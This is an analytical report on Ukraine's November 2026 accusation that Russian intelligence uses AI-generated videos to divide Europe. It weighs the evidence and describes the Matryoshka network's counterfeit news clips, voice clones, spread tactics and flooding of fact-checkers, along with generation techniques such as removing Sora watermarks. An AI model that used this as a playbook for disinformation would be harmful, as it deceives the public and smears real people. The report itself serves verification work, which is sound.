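# Ukraine's claim that Russian intelligence uses AI videos to destabilize Europe

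## What Ukraine's military intelligence said in November 2026

On 19 November 2026, Ukraine's military intelligence agency, the Defence Intelligence Directorate of the Ministry of Defence, accused Russia's intelligence services of using AI-generated videos to run influence operations in the European Union. An influence operation is a coordinated, usually covert effort by a state or its agents to shape opinion or politics in another country. The agency said the videos spread falsehoods about politicians and elections to divide European societies and discredit the Kremlin's opponents. European voters' views of the full-scale war Russia has waged against Ukraine since February 2022 matter to both countries because European governments pay for and supply a large part of Ukraine's defence.

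That accusation combines three claims that need different evidence. Anyone who has a clip can ask the news channel whose logo it carries whether the channel made it. Finding out who ordered the clip is much harder, and usually takes leaked documents, intercepted messages or payment records. Surveys and experiments can test whether the clip changed anyone's mind, but an intelligence agency has no special advantage in answering that question.

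### Some terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, sound or video on request. It helps influence operations by automating content production, according to *Disinformation Actors Already Targeting AI* (2025), a bulletin from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. One person can now do work that once took a writer, an actor and a video editor.

The directorate's statement does not distinguish between deepfakes, other AI-generated material and counterfeit news videos, which call for different evidence. A deepfake is a video, image or sound recording made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. A clip of an invented newsreader is synthetic but is not a deepfake in this sense, because it does not use a real person's likeness. A counterfeit news video carries a real outlet's logo and style although the outlet did not make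 it. It does not require AI, and an editor could produce one with ordinary software long before generative AI existed.

Attribution is a finding about who is behind an operation, with a stated degree of confidence. It can be partial. An investigator may be able to show that the same people run five hundred accounts without knowing who they are, or may identify a company without knowing who hired it. So calling an operation "Russian" can mean anything from "in Russian interests" to "on the orders of a named military unit".

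The Ukrainian reports use the word *spetssluzhby*, literally "special services", a loose term for intelligence and security agencies of any kind. Russia has several of these, and other parts of the Russian state and private contractors do similar work. Ukraine's directorate, abbreviated HUR or often GUR (ГУР in Ukrainian), is easy to confuse with the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

### The statement, claim by claim

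The directorate published its statement on its Telegram channel and its website. In the website title, it described Russia's services as trying to use AI to split Europe. Ukrainian news outlets reported the statement the same day. Their fullest account is a text from the Interfax-Ukraine news agency, which InternetUA published as *ГУР* (2026).

The directorate's broadest claim was that generative AI has become "one of the key tools" of the Russian services for operations meant to split societies and destabilize EU states, as quoted in *ГУР* by Ukrinform, Ukraine's state news agency. "Key" is hard to test. It could mean that AI now makes most of the material, that it lets the services do something they could not do before, or only that they use it a lot. The directorate did not clarify this by giving AI's share of the output or a comparison with earlier operations.

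The directorate also said that Russia had stepped up manipulation and disinformation about elections in Central Europe and was publishing large numbers of false AI-made videos on social media. According to Ukrinform, the directorate thought the purpose was to give people a false picture of political processes. It gave no figures for any period, so there is no baseline for judging the claimed increase. "Central Europe" can also refer to different groups of countries. The press accounts name only one EU country, Germany, and do not link the general claim about elections to any particular vote.

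The directorate said the videos imitate respected media and use their symbols and logos, while generated "speakers" voice narratives that suit the Kremlin and lies about European politicians, their work and the international situation. The quotation marks around "speakers" are the directorate's, as InternetUA quoted it, and it is unclear what the word covers. It could mean an invented presenter with a synthetic face, a real politician or journalist whose likeness the makers have copied, or a synthetic voice reading over ordinary footage. Only copying a real person's likeness or voice would make a video a deepfake.

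Politicians are the main victims in the directorate's account. It said Russian services falsely accuse them of indecent behaviour and crimes, and attribute invented statements to them, to discredit particular office-holders and political forces. This part of the claim depends little on AI, since a made-up quotation can appear in plain text beneath a genuine photograph. In InternetUA's version, the directorate said the services "also" spread such accusations, which leaves open how many of them are made in AI videos.

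The directorate said that Russian services had already used similar methods during election campaigns in Eastern Europe and the South Caucasus (Armenia, Azerbaijan and Georgia). It did not say which countries or when. If true, this would make Ukraine's case much stronger, because a technique used in several countries is easier to trace to a common author than a single burst of clips. But "similar methods" could mean the forged logos, the smears or the use of AI, and independent researchers would have to establish each of these for each election.

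The directorate was most specific about Germany. It accused Russia of manipulating historical memory by spreading calls to divide the country again into the Federal Republic in the west and the communist German Democratic Republic in the east, as it was from 1949 to 1990. It said Russia wanted to deepen disagreements among Germans and create a false impression of high tension in the country. About eleven weeks earlier, *#TimeToDivideGermany* (2026), published by the Italian Digital Media Observatory (IDMO), had already reported findings by NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, that tied the calls to the pro-Russian network Matryoshka.

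In the directorate's view, Moscow's overall aim was to exploit "trigger topics", spread hostility, provoke internal conflicts, and discredit politicians who condemn the war, support Ukraine and press Russia to stop. *РФ розхитує Європу за допомогою штучного інтелекту* (Trotsenko, 2026), an article for the news site Korrespondent, gives a further aim of distracting Europeans from outside threats and from the war itself.

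There is some tension within that list. An operation meant to divide a society has reason to inflame people on every side of an argument, including those who want to stop helping Ukraine, whereas one meant to punish Ukraine's friends would leave those people alone. The two aims can coexist, since attacks on a government that supports Ukraine may also set its citizens against each other. But they would lead to somewhat different choices of victim, which researchers can count.

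### What the directorate left out

In the press accounts, the directorate did not name a Russian agency, a network of accounts, an election, a smeared politician or a news outlet whose logo the makers had stolen. It did not say how many videos, views or accounts there were, or how it knew that AI had made the clips and that Russian services had ordered them. It also did not say how confident it was in its conclusions, which a proper attribution would include.

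Intelligence agencies often have good reason to withhold such things. If the directorate had learned of the operation from an agent or an intercepted call, it could lose the source by saying so. But the clips were on public social media, so a list of links would have revealed nothing about how the directorate got its other information. UNN's *росія застосовує ШІ для дестабілізації ситуації у Європі* (2026) said in its headline that the directorate had given examples, but in the fuller press accounts these are kinds of falsehood, and the German campaign is the only one that an outsider could recognize and look up.

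The directorate described operations aimed at destabilization, but it did not report that any country had become less stable as a result. A real Russian operation can still achieve very little. Headlines tended to obscure this difference. Trotsenko's, which translates roughly as "Russia is shaking Europe with the help of artificial intelligence", presents the effort as working.

Neither InternetUA nor Trotsenko printed a Russian reply to the statement. Neither Kyiv's accusation nor a denial from Moscow would settle much.

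### The directorate and its part in the war

The directorate both gathers intelligence and fights. Around the time of the statement, its head, Oleh Ivashchenko, was meeting the commanders of its special units on the Zaporizhzhia front in southern Ukraine, according to Ukrinform's *Начальник ГУР провів наради з командирами спецпідрозділів на Запорізькому напрямку* (2026). The directorate also strikes targets far behind the front. In late November it reported destroying a Russian air and space reconnaissance system in one such attack, described in Ukrinform's *Далекобійна операція ГУР* (2026). State and intelligence leaders draw up the strategy for operations inside Russia, one of the directorate's unit commanders said in Ukrinform's *Командир підрозділу ГУР пояснив, як обирають цілі для ударів по Росії* (2026).

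The agency also publishes a great deal, including intelligence about Russian military projects. *Russia developing new satellite communications system for military use, HUR says* (Rannou, 2026), published in the Kyiv Independent a week after the statement on AI videos, covers one such project, a planned satellite communications system called Innosat. The Telegram statement on AI videos is numbered 9992, and a post from mid-July is numbered 8906. The numbering is not an exact count of announcements, but it suggests that the agency addresses the public many times a week.

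The directorate regularly speaks about Russian influence operations. In July 2026 one of its representatives, Andrii Cherniak, said that Russia's "information machine" was making ever more use of new technology, above all AI, and would exploit every gap left in Europe, according to UNN's *рф использует каждую информационную щель в Европе для влияния* (2026). He was speaking at the launch of a joint study by Ukraine's Centre for Countering Disinformation and the EU's diplomatic service on Russia's campaign against Ukraine's integration with Europe. At the beginning of October the directorate warned partner countries that Russian services were preparing hybrid operations (hostile acts short of open war, such as sabotage, cyberattacks and disinformation) in EU and NATO states, according to Kostenko's *Росія готує гібридні операції* (2026). It said the operations were meant to weaken support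 for Ukraine and reduce NATO's capabilities.

Ukraine's Foreign Intelligence Service, which is separate from the directorate, has made a similar accusation. It reported signs that Russia was using OpenAI's models to produce fake news and was targeting specific audiences on social media, according to Ukrinform's *Russia exploits AI in circulating propaganda*. Both agencies belong to the Ukrainian government, so their claims do not independently confirm each other.

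The statement came on a day of intense diplomacy over the war. That morning, UNN ran headlines reporting that Presidents Trump, Xi and Putin had opened a three-way summit in China, and that the American envoys Steve Witkoff and Jared Kushner had left for Berlin to meet President Zelensky and European representatives. The directorate had been issuing similar warnings for months, so the timing is not evidence of a motive.

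### How far to trust an interested source

Ukraine has a stake in what Europeans believe about Russian interference because it needs their money and weapons. It also gains if they come to see hostility towards Ukraine as something Russia manufactures. The directorate runs information operations, as military intelligence agencies in wartime generally do, and considers the likely effect when it chooses what to publish. It could mislead without inventing anything, by picking the worst examples, treating scattered clips as one campaign, or attributing the work of sympathizers and freelancers to the Russian state.

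EU states also treat the directorate as more than an ally's press office. *Austrian court again remands 2 Ukrainians linked to military intelligence* (Hodunova, 2026) reports that in late November an Austrian court again remanded two alleged employees of the directorate on suspicion of espionage. The suspicion does not establish their guilt, and the case has no bearing on whether a particular video is fake. But it is a reminder that the agency pursues Ukraine's interests on European soil, and these may not always coincide with those of its host countries.

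However, an agency at war with Russia can question prisoners, examine captured phones and computers, intercept communications and recruit agents. Researchers who study influence operations from outside mostly see the finished posts and must infer who made them. The directorate could therefore know things about who gives the orders that no university or fact-checking group can find out. It may also be a victim of the methods it describes. Trotsenko noted its earlier warning that Russia had created fake copies of its website and social media pages to discredit it.

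The directorate's special access is a reason to think it may well know what Russian intelligence is doing. But it showed no evidence from that access, so readers can't tell which of its statements rest on captured documents and which on news reports.

A source's stake in a claim makes its testimony weaker evidence, but not worthless. Suppose a reader starts out undecided, at 50 per cent, and judges that the directorate would publish such an accusation nine times in ten if it were true and six times in ten if it were false. The ratio is 1.5, so the reader should move from 50 to 60 per cent. A source with no stake might be just as likely to publish a true accusation but publish a false one only one time in ten. Its ratio would be 9, and the same reader should move to 90 per cent. These figures are invented, but an accusation is some evidence whenever the source is even slightly more likely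 to make it if it is true than if it is false. Dismissing the directorate's accusation outright would therefore be a mistake. It would also mean ignoring the country that Russia attacks most and that has had the most opportunity to study Russian methods.

The claim therefore needs to be checked by someone who does not share Ukraine's interest in the answer, though few of those who investigate Russian operations have no stake at all. *Берлін звинуватив росію у гібридній кампанії та закликав ЄС посилити санкції* (Kotsiuruba, 2026) reported that Germany's government made its own accusation of a Russian hybrid campaign at the start of September and sought EU sanctions on people linked to it. Germany is also a party to the dispute, but it has its own agencies and its own reasons for caution. Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service MI6, warned at the Doha Forum on 5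 December that AI could amplify Russian disinformation, according to *MI6 Warns AI Could Amplify Russia’s Information War Against the West* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). Her warning lends the directorate's account some plausibility, but it is too general to confirm any particular video.

The checker should also have its own evidence. NewsGuard published its findings on the German campaign well before the directorate made its statement. If the directorate's analysts relied on those findings or similar ones, the statement and NewsGuard's report count as a single piece of evidence. It is unclear from the press accounts whether they did. It is safer to give weight to those who collected the clips, traced the accounts or obtained the documents themselves, and to treat the directorate's statement mainly as a list of things to look for.

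### Six claims to test

Without the rhetoric, the accusation made by the directorate and the headlines consists of six claims. Some could be well founded even if others are not.

1. The videos are counterfeit news: they bear the logos and imitate the style of real media outlets that did not make them.
2. AI makes them. The claim needs breaking down, since a clip may combine a synthetic voice with genuine footage and a logo that somebody pasted in by hand.
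3. They are aimed at elections, which means more than that they mention politicians. Their timing, their language and their choice of victims should follow particular votes.
4. Russian intelligence services run them. Proof that the makers are Russian, or that they favour Russia, would fall short of this.
5. Their purpose is to divide European societies. Internal documents would be the best evidence of that, and the pattern of subjects and victims the next best.
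6. They destabilize the countries they reach. This requires evidence of an effect on opinions, votes or trust, and a large number on a view counter is not such evidence.

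## How a counterfeit news video is built and spread

The first of the six claims is the easiest to check. In the summer of 2026, Deutsche Welle (DW), Germany's international broadcaster, checked it for a video in the style of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The video reported a survey in which a large majority of western Germans considered reunification a "historic mistake". Eurostat replied that it had produced neither the video nor the survey (Weber, 2026, *Fact check*).

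A news video is counterfeit when it misrepresents who made it. Its content may be absurd, half true or almost entirely genuine. In early 2024, somebody took a video about farmers' protests from DW's YouTube channel, added a few false screenshots and turned it into a report that the farmers were protesting against military aid for Ukraine. *Operation Overload* (Atanasova, Lesplingart and colleagues, 2024) compared the two videos and found that DW's original did not contain that claim.

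Other forgeries need other checks. For a deepfake of a politician, a checker can contact the politician's office and look for the original recordings. In a staged "witness" video, an actor or a synthetic figure plays a nurse, a former employee or a victim with a terrible story. The video isn't attributed to a newsroom that could deny making it, so a checker has to find out whether the witness exists. A cloned news website copies a newspaper's pages at a slightly different web address, which is visible in the address bar. An openly partisan clip can be just as false as any of these, but its makers don't impersonate a news outlet such as the BBC.

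Deepfakes and counterfeit news reports overlap in practice. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a reprint of a WIRED article, describes a video in which Isabelle Bourdon of the University of Montpellier seems to urge Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany. The footage came from the university's YouTube channel, where Bourdon was talking about a prize, and the voice was a clone. The deepfake came from Matryoshka, a network that also produces counterfeit news reports.

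### One video, step by step

Atanasova and colleagues, who work for the Finnish software company CheckFirst and the organisation Reset Tech, collected more than 150 Matryoshka videos from July 2023 to April 2024. Over 85 per cent carried the logos of reputable Western media. One was a supposed Euronews report about a Ukrainian refugee, Kateryna Ivanchenko, who had opened a beauty salon in Poland where clients lost weight by letting mosquitoes bite them.

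The makers copy an outlet's logo, layout and lettering, and some add closing credits. Ten clips attributed to the newspaper Le Figaro and the broadcaster RFI ended with the names of people who really work there. The copies are rarely perfect, and in a few cases the makers left in the watermark of their free editing program. Weber recommends comparing the typography with the outlet's real videos and looking for the clip on its official account.

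The pictures are usually taken from unrelated sources. The footage of "Ivanchenko" shows police in Gdańsk arresting a Polish woman, and they had posted it on YouTube in 2021. A clip with the logo of the German channel BR24 ridiculed a Ukrainian who had supposedly stolen, cooked and eaten tropical fish from the Berlin aquarium. His photograph came from a Russian dating site. Atanasova and colleagues traced it with a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture. Any reader can do the same with a still from a video.

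The makers then add something that sounds like evidence, such as a statistic or a real person's authority. The "Eurostat" survey result, for example, came with no details of how the survey was conducted. For a clip about economic crisis in France, the makers inserted a 2022 interview with the French economist Philippe Aghion. In another, under the BBC's logo, they attributed invented statements to a former NATO secretary general and three researchers from the investigative group Bellingcat, to support a story that the Ukrainian president's chief of staff had paid $27 million for a place on *Time* magazine's list of influential people. Because these people exist, looking up their names would only reassure a viewer, who would need to check the quotations instead.

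The story is often based on a real event. France had a growing number of bedbug infestations in 2023, and the makers exaggerated this into an epidemic that would ruin the Paris Olympics. When the US House of Representatives approved military aid for Ukraine in April 2024, a fake New York Times video appeared almost at once, with a supposed warning from Hamas that the weapons would end up with terrorists.

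The earlier videos, described by Atanasova and colleagues, had no narrator. They ran for two minutes at most and used subtitles and library music to tell the story. By the first quarter of 2025, the makers were adding AI-generated speech to what seemed to be real footage of academics, reporters or police officers. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation based in London, found this in roughly 40 per cent of the videos it reviewed for *Stolen voices* (2025).

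VIGINUM, the French government service that detects foreign digital interference, reported in its technical report *Matriochka* (2024) that most of Matryoshka's material appeared first on Russian-language Telegram channels. For example, a fake Spiegel report about a goalkeeper was on Telegram on the evening of 28 April 2024 and on X at midday on 30 April. VIGINUM inferred that the makers had originally meant such clips for Russian speakers and that the operators reused them with little effort against Western targets.

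On Bluesky, a newer and smaller network than X, the operators impersonated moderately well-known people, from political candidates to university staff, who had not yet opened accounts there. *Operation Overload* (Fecher, Warren and colleagues, 2026) documents this tactic in January and February 2025. The operators began using TikTok in late May. By the end of June, ISD had found more than 60 of their TikTok accounts, over half of them posing as Euronews staff (*Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*, 2025).

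Automated accounts make the clip look popular, so its engagement counts are poor evidence of how many people saw it. On X, ISD saw reposts arrive either all within the same minute or one per minute for hours. Some TikTok accounts had more likes than views, which is unlikely with human viewers.

Finally, the operators send the clip to journalists and fact-checkers. According to VIGINUM's reconstruction, two or three accounts usually post the clip on X within minutes of each other. Half an hour to 45 minutes later, two or three others start sharing it in replies to newsrooms, fact-checking teams and public figures, asking them to verify it. They post these replies every 45 seconds on average, for several hours, to between 50 and 150 recipients. The accounts usually swap roles for the next clip.

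VIGINUM thought people were probably sending these messages by hand, from a fixed list, because they made human mistakes. One pasted text that belonged to another account. Another, apparently looking for the magazine Le Nouvel Obs, wrote to an unrelated user whose name contained "lobs".

The accounts that spread the videos often look odd. Some were new, with a computer-generated portrait and no followers. Others had a real history that did not match their later posts. Atanasova and colleagues found one with a photograph of a teenager from Puerto Rico. It had posted in Spanish until March 2014, then posted nothing for nine years before it began spreading the network's videos, including one with the CIA's logo.

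The same requests arrive by email. Twenty organisations gave Atanasova and colleagues 221 messages with subject lines such as "Please check" and "Bedbug news", in which supposed concerned citizens asked whether a story was true and supplied links, mostly to Telegram. The senders wrote from Monday to Friday but not on Western bank holidays, which suggests that sending the emails was their job. Two years later Weber noticed that the posts about German candidates also dropped off at weekends.

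### Why write to fact-checkers?

Atanasova and colleagues chose the name Operation Overload because they thought the operators' main goal was to wear out the people who investigate disinformation. A fact-checker who investigates a false story about a mosquito salon has less time for more dangerous falsehoods. They also proposed that the operators wanted publicity, since an article debunking a clip shows it to readers who would otherwise never have seen it.

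Their best evidence is the choice of recipients. The accounts on X addressed more than 800 organisations in over 75 countries, and nearly 70 per cent of the recipients were journalists, news outlets or fact-checkers. Further evidence comes from February 2024, when a journalist at the German newsroom CORRECTIV answered one of the emails with an assessment of the stories. The sender professed to trust CORRECTIV's judgement and asked whether as many people as possible could see its work.

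VIGINUM thought the main aim was probably to discredit fact-checkers and Western media, and that reaching an audience was secondary. One false image that the operators sent to 162 X accounts had just 720 views eight days later. VIGINUM also observed that outlets which responded received many more requests, meant to overwhelm their capacity to investigate.

The operators' motive is inferred from their behavior, and some of that behavior has a simpler explanation. A reply beneath a news agency's post puts the clip in front of that agency's readers, so an operator who cared only about reach might write to the same accounts. The message to CORRECTIV suits seeking publicity better than wasting fact-checkers' time. The two goals also call for different clips, since any clip takes a fact-checker some time, but only a plausible or shocking one is likely to make news. The operators may well want both,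 and replying on X takes so little effort that they can pursue the two together.

The burden on fact-checkers is better established than the motive. For about 50 of the fakes, Atanasova and colleagues found 250 articles by fact-checkers and other media, many of which repeated another organisation's work. The New Arab identified two cases in which the campaign disrupted fact-checking outlets' work. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network responded that hostile actors often target its members because of their work (EFCSN, 2024).

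The time the operation takes up depends partly on how its targets respond. In July 2025 ISD recommended reporting on Matryoshka only when real users engaged with a clip, the tactics changed, or a large dataset revealed patterns that could help platforms and users detect the material. CheckFirst's *Operation Overload*, the summary of a third investigation with Reset Tech, advises journalists who do discuss a fake to explain the campaign behind it. Both approaches have drawbacks. Ignoring a clip saves a newsroom time and denies the operators publicity, but it leaves the person accused in the clip without a public correction.

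### The network since 2023

VIGINUM dates the first known case to 5 September 2023, when an account on X asked various media to verify a false Fox News report. The operation's emails go back at least to August of that year. Agence France-Presse and Antibot4Navalny, an anonymous research collective, exposed the activity on X in January 2024 (Recorded Future, 2024). Antibot4Navalny called it Matryoshka, after the Russian nesting doll, because the accounts hide behind one another and the falsehoods spread in layers, according to The Insider's *Russia's Matryoshka bots impersonate celebrities in new campaign targeting U.S. midterms* (2026). Atanasova and colleagues had meanwhile been following the same clips on Telegram and in emails, and used a new name because "Matryoshka" then covered only the activity on X. Some researchers also call the network Storm-1679.

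The CheckFirst and VIGINUM reports both appeared in June 2024. Atanasova and colleagues had the emails, while VIGINUM reconstructed at least 90 separate operations on X and counted more than 500 accounts that received the requests. The reports are useful checks on each other but not wholly independent, because a VIGINUM team leader reviewed the CheckFirst report and VIGINUM's report cites it.

Besides videos, the network at that time circulated forged screenshots of news articles, fake Instagram posts attributed to celebrities, and photographs of city walls with digitally added graffiti. It often combined these so that one forgery seemed to confirm another. A doctored graffiti photograph, for example, might reappear in a fake screenshot of the newspaper Le Parisien. In the summer of 2024 the network added imitation TikTok videos and magazine covers, according to CheckFirst's September update,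 *Operation Overload*.

A year later the operators had simplified their work. Between the first and second quarters of 2025, the share of posts on X that imitated media organisations rose from 50 to 70 per cent, and the share in English rose from 69 to 96 per cent. ISD thought the operators were probably trying to produce more content faster. The network was still active after the Ukrainian directorate made its accusation. On 24 November 2026, Euronews' *Matryoshka* (2026) reported that the network was targeting Spain's election.

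### Counting the fakes

By late July 2026, NewsGuard had counted 723 false reports that imitated 134 news brands. It published the figure in its August article on the German campaign and did not limit the count to the Matryoshka network. NewsGuard described imitation as a common tactic in Russian operations and central to Matryoshka.

Between March 2023 and September 2026, NewsGuard found at least 906 false reports published under the names of 163 outlets in 21 countries, which it attributed to three Kremlin-linked campaigns. Euronews was impersonated most often, in 82 reports, according to Novaknown's *Russia Put 906 Fake Reports Under 163 Real News Brands* (2026). The period begins six months before the first Matryoshka case that VIGINUM recorded.

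If NewsGuard counted the same way both times, it added 183 reports in about two months, or about 90 a month, up from an average of about 18 a month before that. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* gives in its title a rise of 850 per cent in a year, or nine and a half times as many. Growth this large is probably real, but analysts also find more when they look harder, and some of the additions may be older clips they had missed.

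Other totals measure different things. DW's figure of more than 180 for the German state elections counts posts, and several posts can carry the same video. CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted nearly 600 separate fakes in less than a year starting in September 2024, along with more than 700 emails, but the fakes included images and impersonations of individuals. Adding these figures would count some clips twice, and none of them is complete.

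### One anonymous archive

Many of these findings originated with Antibot4Navalny, a collective that tracks X accounts promoting Russian operations. It is named after Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024. The group records what the accounts post, preserving evidence that would otherwise be lost when a platform deletes a clip or suspends an account. In a 2024 interview with The Record, one of its leaders described a very small organisation with one full-time worker, some regular volunteers, and dozens of followers who help when asked. The group spent most of its time collecting data on the accounts' nightly activity and could not afford to automate the work. Losing free access to X's data had made large-scale detection much harder.

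In a little over six months, media outside Russia had quoted the group in about 60 stories, and journalists and researchers have continued to rely on it. DW took its 180 posts from the group's archive. The group gave The Insider the clips in which American celebrities seem to attack Democrats under a CNN logo, along with the links tying the accounts to Matryoshka. NewsGuard credits the group with identifying the campaign to divide Germany, and Fecher and colleagues had its help on Bluesky. A reader who sees the same campaign in three of these sources may think that three teams discovered it separately, when they all started from the group's list. If the group wrongly assigned an account to Matryoshka, everyone who relied on that list could repeat the mistake.

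A newsroom can check whether a clip is false without relying on whoever found it. DW did this by asking the police about a supposed murder by Berlin's mayor and a university about a supposed sex scandal. Checking that a clip belongs to Matryoshka is harder, because that judgement depends on how the accounts behave and which other accounts they work with. The Insider saw links to the original posts but sensibly withheld them to avoid spreading the falsehoods, so readers have to rely on its word and the collective's.

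The archive's omissions are the hardest thing to check. The group is small and began on X, so it will see more of what happens there than elsewhere, and an apparent surge could partly reflect where its members were looking. Anonymity may protect them from Russian retaliation, but it also keeps outsiders from judging their training, funding or record of errors. The group also takes a side, as its name makes clear. It has only one full-time member, so the record could stop if that person fell ill or ran out of money.

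Two other investigations found evidence of the network without relying on Antibot4Navalny's archive. Atanasova and colleagues obtained emails directly from the newsrooms that had received them, and ISD found roughly 300 accounts for the second quarter of 2025 by searching for subjects and targets typical of Russian operations. Both found the same stolen logos and coordinated posting. The evidence that Matryoshka is a single network is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular total drawn from Antibot4Navalny's files.

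### How Storm-1516 and Doppelgänger differ

Storm-1516, a separate Russian operation, invents a scandal and then fabricates a source for it. A supposed witness or insider makes the accusation in a staged video, or a forged document appears, and a website posing as a news outlet presents the story as its own discovery. A false story from the summer of 2024 fits this pattern, although The Record did not name the operation responsible when it described the story. It claimed that Ukraine's first lady had bought a $4.8 million Bugatti in Paris with American military aid, citing an unnamed source and showing a picture of an invoice. The dealership denied it, but the story had already gone viral. Such a story takes time and care because it depends on one accusation catching on, whereas Matryoshka can release a dozen crude clips and lose little if people ignore them all. The logo test also doesn't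 work on a news site that was never a real outlet.

Doppelgänger, which began in 2022, builds copies of well-known Western news sites, fills them with false articles and uses automated accounts to send readers there. Bernhard, Hock and Thust (2024), in *Inside Doppelganger*, found that European companies supplied part of the internet infrastructure that kept the copies online. A hosting company can therefore interrupt Doppelgänger by cutting off a site, whereas a Matryoshka clip plays inside X or TikTok, so the platform decides whether to remove it. Doppelgänger has used counterfeit videos too. In March 2023, months before the first known Matryoshka case, it paid to promote a video on Facebook, under Le Figaro's name, that blamed the United States and Britain for sabotaging the Nord Stream gas pipelines. A stolen logo alone therefore does not identify the operation, and investigators also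 have to look at where the clip first appeared, which accounts carried it and whether it led viewers to another site.

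## Which parts of the videos are made with AI

Checking whether AI makes the videos means taking each clip apart, because people use the label "AI-generated" both for a film in which software made only the narrator's voice and for one in which nobody ever stood in front of a camera. The cases fall roughly on a scale:

| What AI makes | What is still real | What a checker can do |
|---|---|---|
| A narrator's voice | The footage, though it may show something unrelated | Trace the footage |
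| The voice of a real person | Footage of that person | Find the original recording and ask the person |
| Lips, a face or an added figure | Most of the picture | Compare it with the original and look for wrong proportions |
| The whole scene and its speakers | Nothing | Look for a generator's watermark and for physical impossibilities |

A clip's place on this scale depends only on how its makers produced it. It has no bearing on how false the story is.

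### Synthetic voices over real footage

The simplest use of AI is to generate the narrator's voice. Weber found an AI-generated voice in the video that falsely accused Berlin's mayor, Kai Wegner, of murdering a professional tennis player. To make such a voice-over, the user types a script into text-to-speech software and picks a voice. Developers train the software on many hours of transcribed speech until it can predict how a new sentence should sound, and it then turns that prediction into a sound wave.

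AI narration lets a foreign operation make videos without its staff being heard. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes a TikTok operation that accused Ukraine's leaders of corruption in thousands of videos in seven languages. Its Russian producers used AI narrators with neutral accents, which helped them avoid attribution. But many people use AI narrators for other reasons. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) found them in most of the videos on a group of channels about the war. Five of the channels also had AI-generated newsreaders behind digital desks.

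To clone a voice, the software also takes a sample of one person's speech and reduces it to numbers that describe traits such as pitch, timbre and rhythm. Those numbers steer the speech generator, so whatever the user types comes out in that person's voice. Seconds of speech are enough, according to The Decoder's *Tom Hanks battles an AI doppelganger in a dental insurance scam*, so anyone who has given a recorded lecture is a possible victim.

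The videos have often impersonated university staff. A 2024 clip opens with genuine footage of the British historian Ronald Hutton talking about folklore. The picture then changes to a portrait of President Zelensky, while a clone of Hutton's voice calls him a vampire who feeds on the lives of the citizens he sends to war. Because Hutton is no longer on screen, the makers did not have to match his lips to the new words. The University of Bristol analysed the clip for The Insider and confirmed the use of AI, according to the article reproduced in the AI Incident Database. The original recording was about folklore and vampires and did not mention Ukraine.

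Alan Read, a professor of theatre at King's College London, learned of a fake clip of himself when an obscure account tagged him in it. The makers had taken a reel posted by the college and added a near-identical voice that berated Emmanuel Macron and described Western leaders as aboard a Titanic named "European Union". In *The AI videos supercharging Russia's online disinformation campaigns*, an article for BBC Monitoring, Mosolova reports that NewsGuard saw patterns pointing to Matryoshka. In Human Rights Watch's *A Fake Daily Brief* (2025), the presenter described how somebody had used past episodes of the programme to fake a new one, full of lies about Ukrainian refugees. The presenter guessed that a supporter of Russia's invasion was responsible but had no proof.

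In the campaign to divide Germany, the makers of one clip laid an AI voice over authentic stock footage of the American actor James Marsters, so that he seemed to join the campaign. NewsGuard's analysts heard a monotone typical of AI narration. The clip is a deepfake, but it is harder to classify as a synthetic narrator or a voice clone because the makers could have used a ready-made voice or copied Marsters's own.

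### Changed faces and added soldiers

If the speaker stays on screen, the mouth has to match the new soundtrack. Lip-sync software, trained on footage of people talking, cuts the soundtrack into very short slices and predicts a mouth shape for each. It then repaints the lower part of the face in every frame and blends the edges. A face swap replaces the whole face but keeps the original person's expression and head position. Both tend to fail when the software has little information, for example when the speaker turns sideways or a hand passes in front of the mouth.

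Either technique could have produced the clips of two Ukrainian lawmakers that pro-Kremlin Telegram channels circulated in August 2026. The lawmakers seemed to call for surrender and peace talks, and the clips got about 130,000 views in two weeks, according to gen-ai.news' *Pro-Kremlin deepfakes put surrender rhetoric in the mouths of Ukrainian lawmakers* (2026), which drew on NewsGuard's research.

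Russian military sources have altered footage differently, by adding people to it. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research organisation that maps the front, has tracked videos of Russian soldiers raising flags in Ukrainian towns that Russia had not taken. ISW's *Russia Is Integrating AI Models into Its Cognitive Warfare Campaign Against Ukraine* (2026) reports at least 35 suspected cases between 1 June and 30 August 2026. The towns in the footage are often real, but the soldiers and flags are AI-generated. In one clip, a soldier has impossible proportions and suddenly vanishes. In another, a flag melts into a roof. The makers cut, zoom and pan so viewers see the figures only briefly.

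To verify a claimed advance, researchers have relied throughout the war on matching the buildings and roads in a video to maps and satellite pictures. That check fails on these videos because the location is correct even though the soldier was never there. Some of the people posting the clips supplied maps to help with the matching.

However, ISW did not think Moscow was centrally producing the videos. It described a grassroots effort by several military bloggers and some units, a few of which may have wanted to convince their superiors that they had met a deadline. A Russian source claimed that a regiment's commander lost his post after his unit published such footage. ISW also called the videos part of a deliberate campaign to make a Russian victory look inevitable. Both judgements can be true if the leadership uses clips it did not order, and the defence ministry and one army's official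 channel did post suspected examples. Even so, a regiment's false claim about a village is poor evidence of what Russian intelligence does in Germany.

### Scenes that nobody filmed

A video can be made entirely with AI from a typed description. Developers train a typical text-to-video model by adding random noise to captioned clips and having the model remove it. To make a new video, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, using the description to guide each one. It works on many frames together, which keeps the movement smooth. But the model produces what is likely to look right and does not reliably track what is in the scene, so limbs and objects can appear or vanish. Many models also accept a photograph or a video as a starting point, which is one way to put a real town or a real face into a generated clip.

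OpenAI's Sora 2 made AI videos markedly more realistic in the autumn of 2025. From early November, as Russian troops fought for the Ukrainian city of Pokrovsk, clips of Ukrainian soldiers weeping, surrendering or begging not to go to the front spread widely on social media. For the German-Austrian Digital Media Observatory's *Weeping soldiers, allegations of desertion* (2026), fact-checkers from Agence France-Presse (AFP) examined more than 70 accounts that shared such clips in German, French, Polish and Slovak. They saw a soldier walking easily with his leg in plaster and another, seemingly headless, jumping in the background. Some clips still carried the Sora logo. In others, somebody had covered it with text or apparently removed it, and Russian-language tutorials on how to do this were easy to find.

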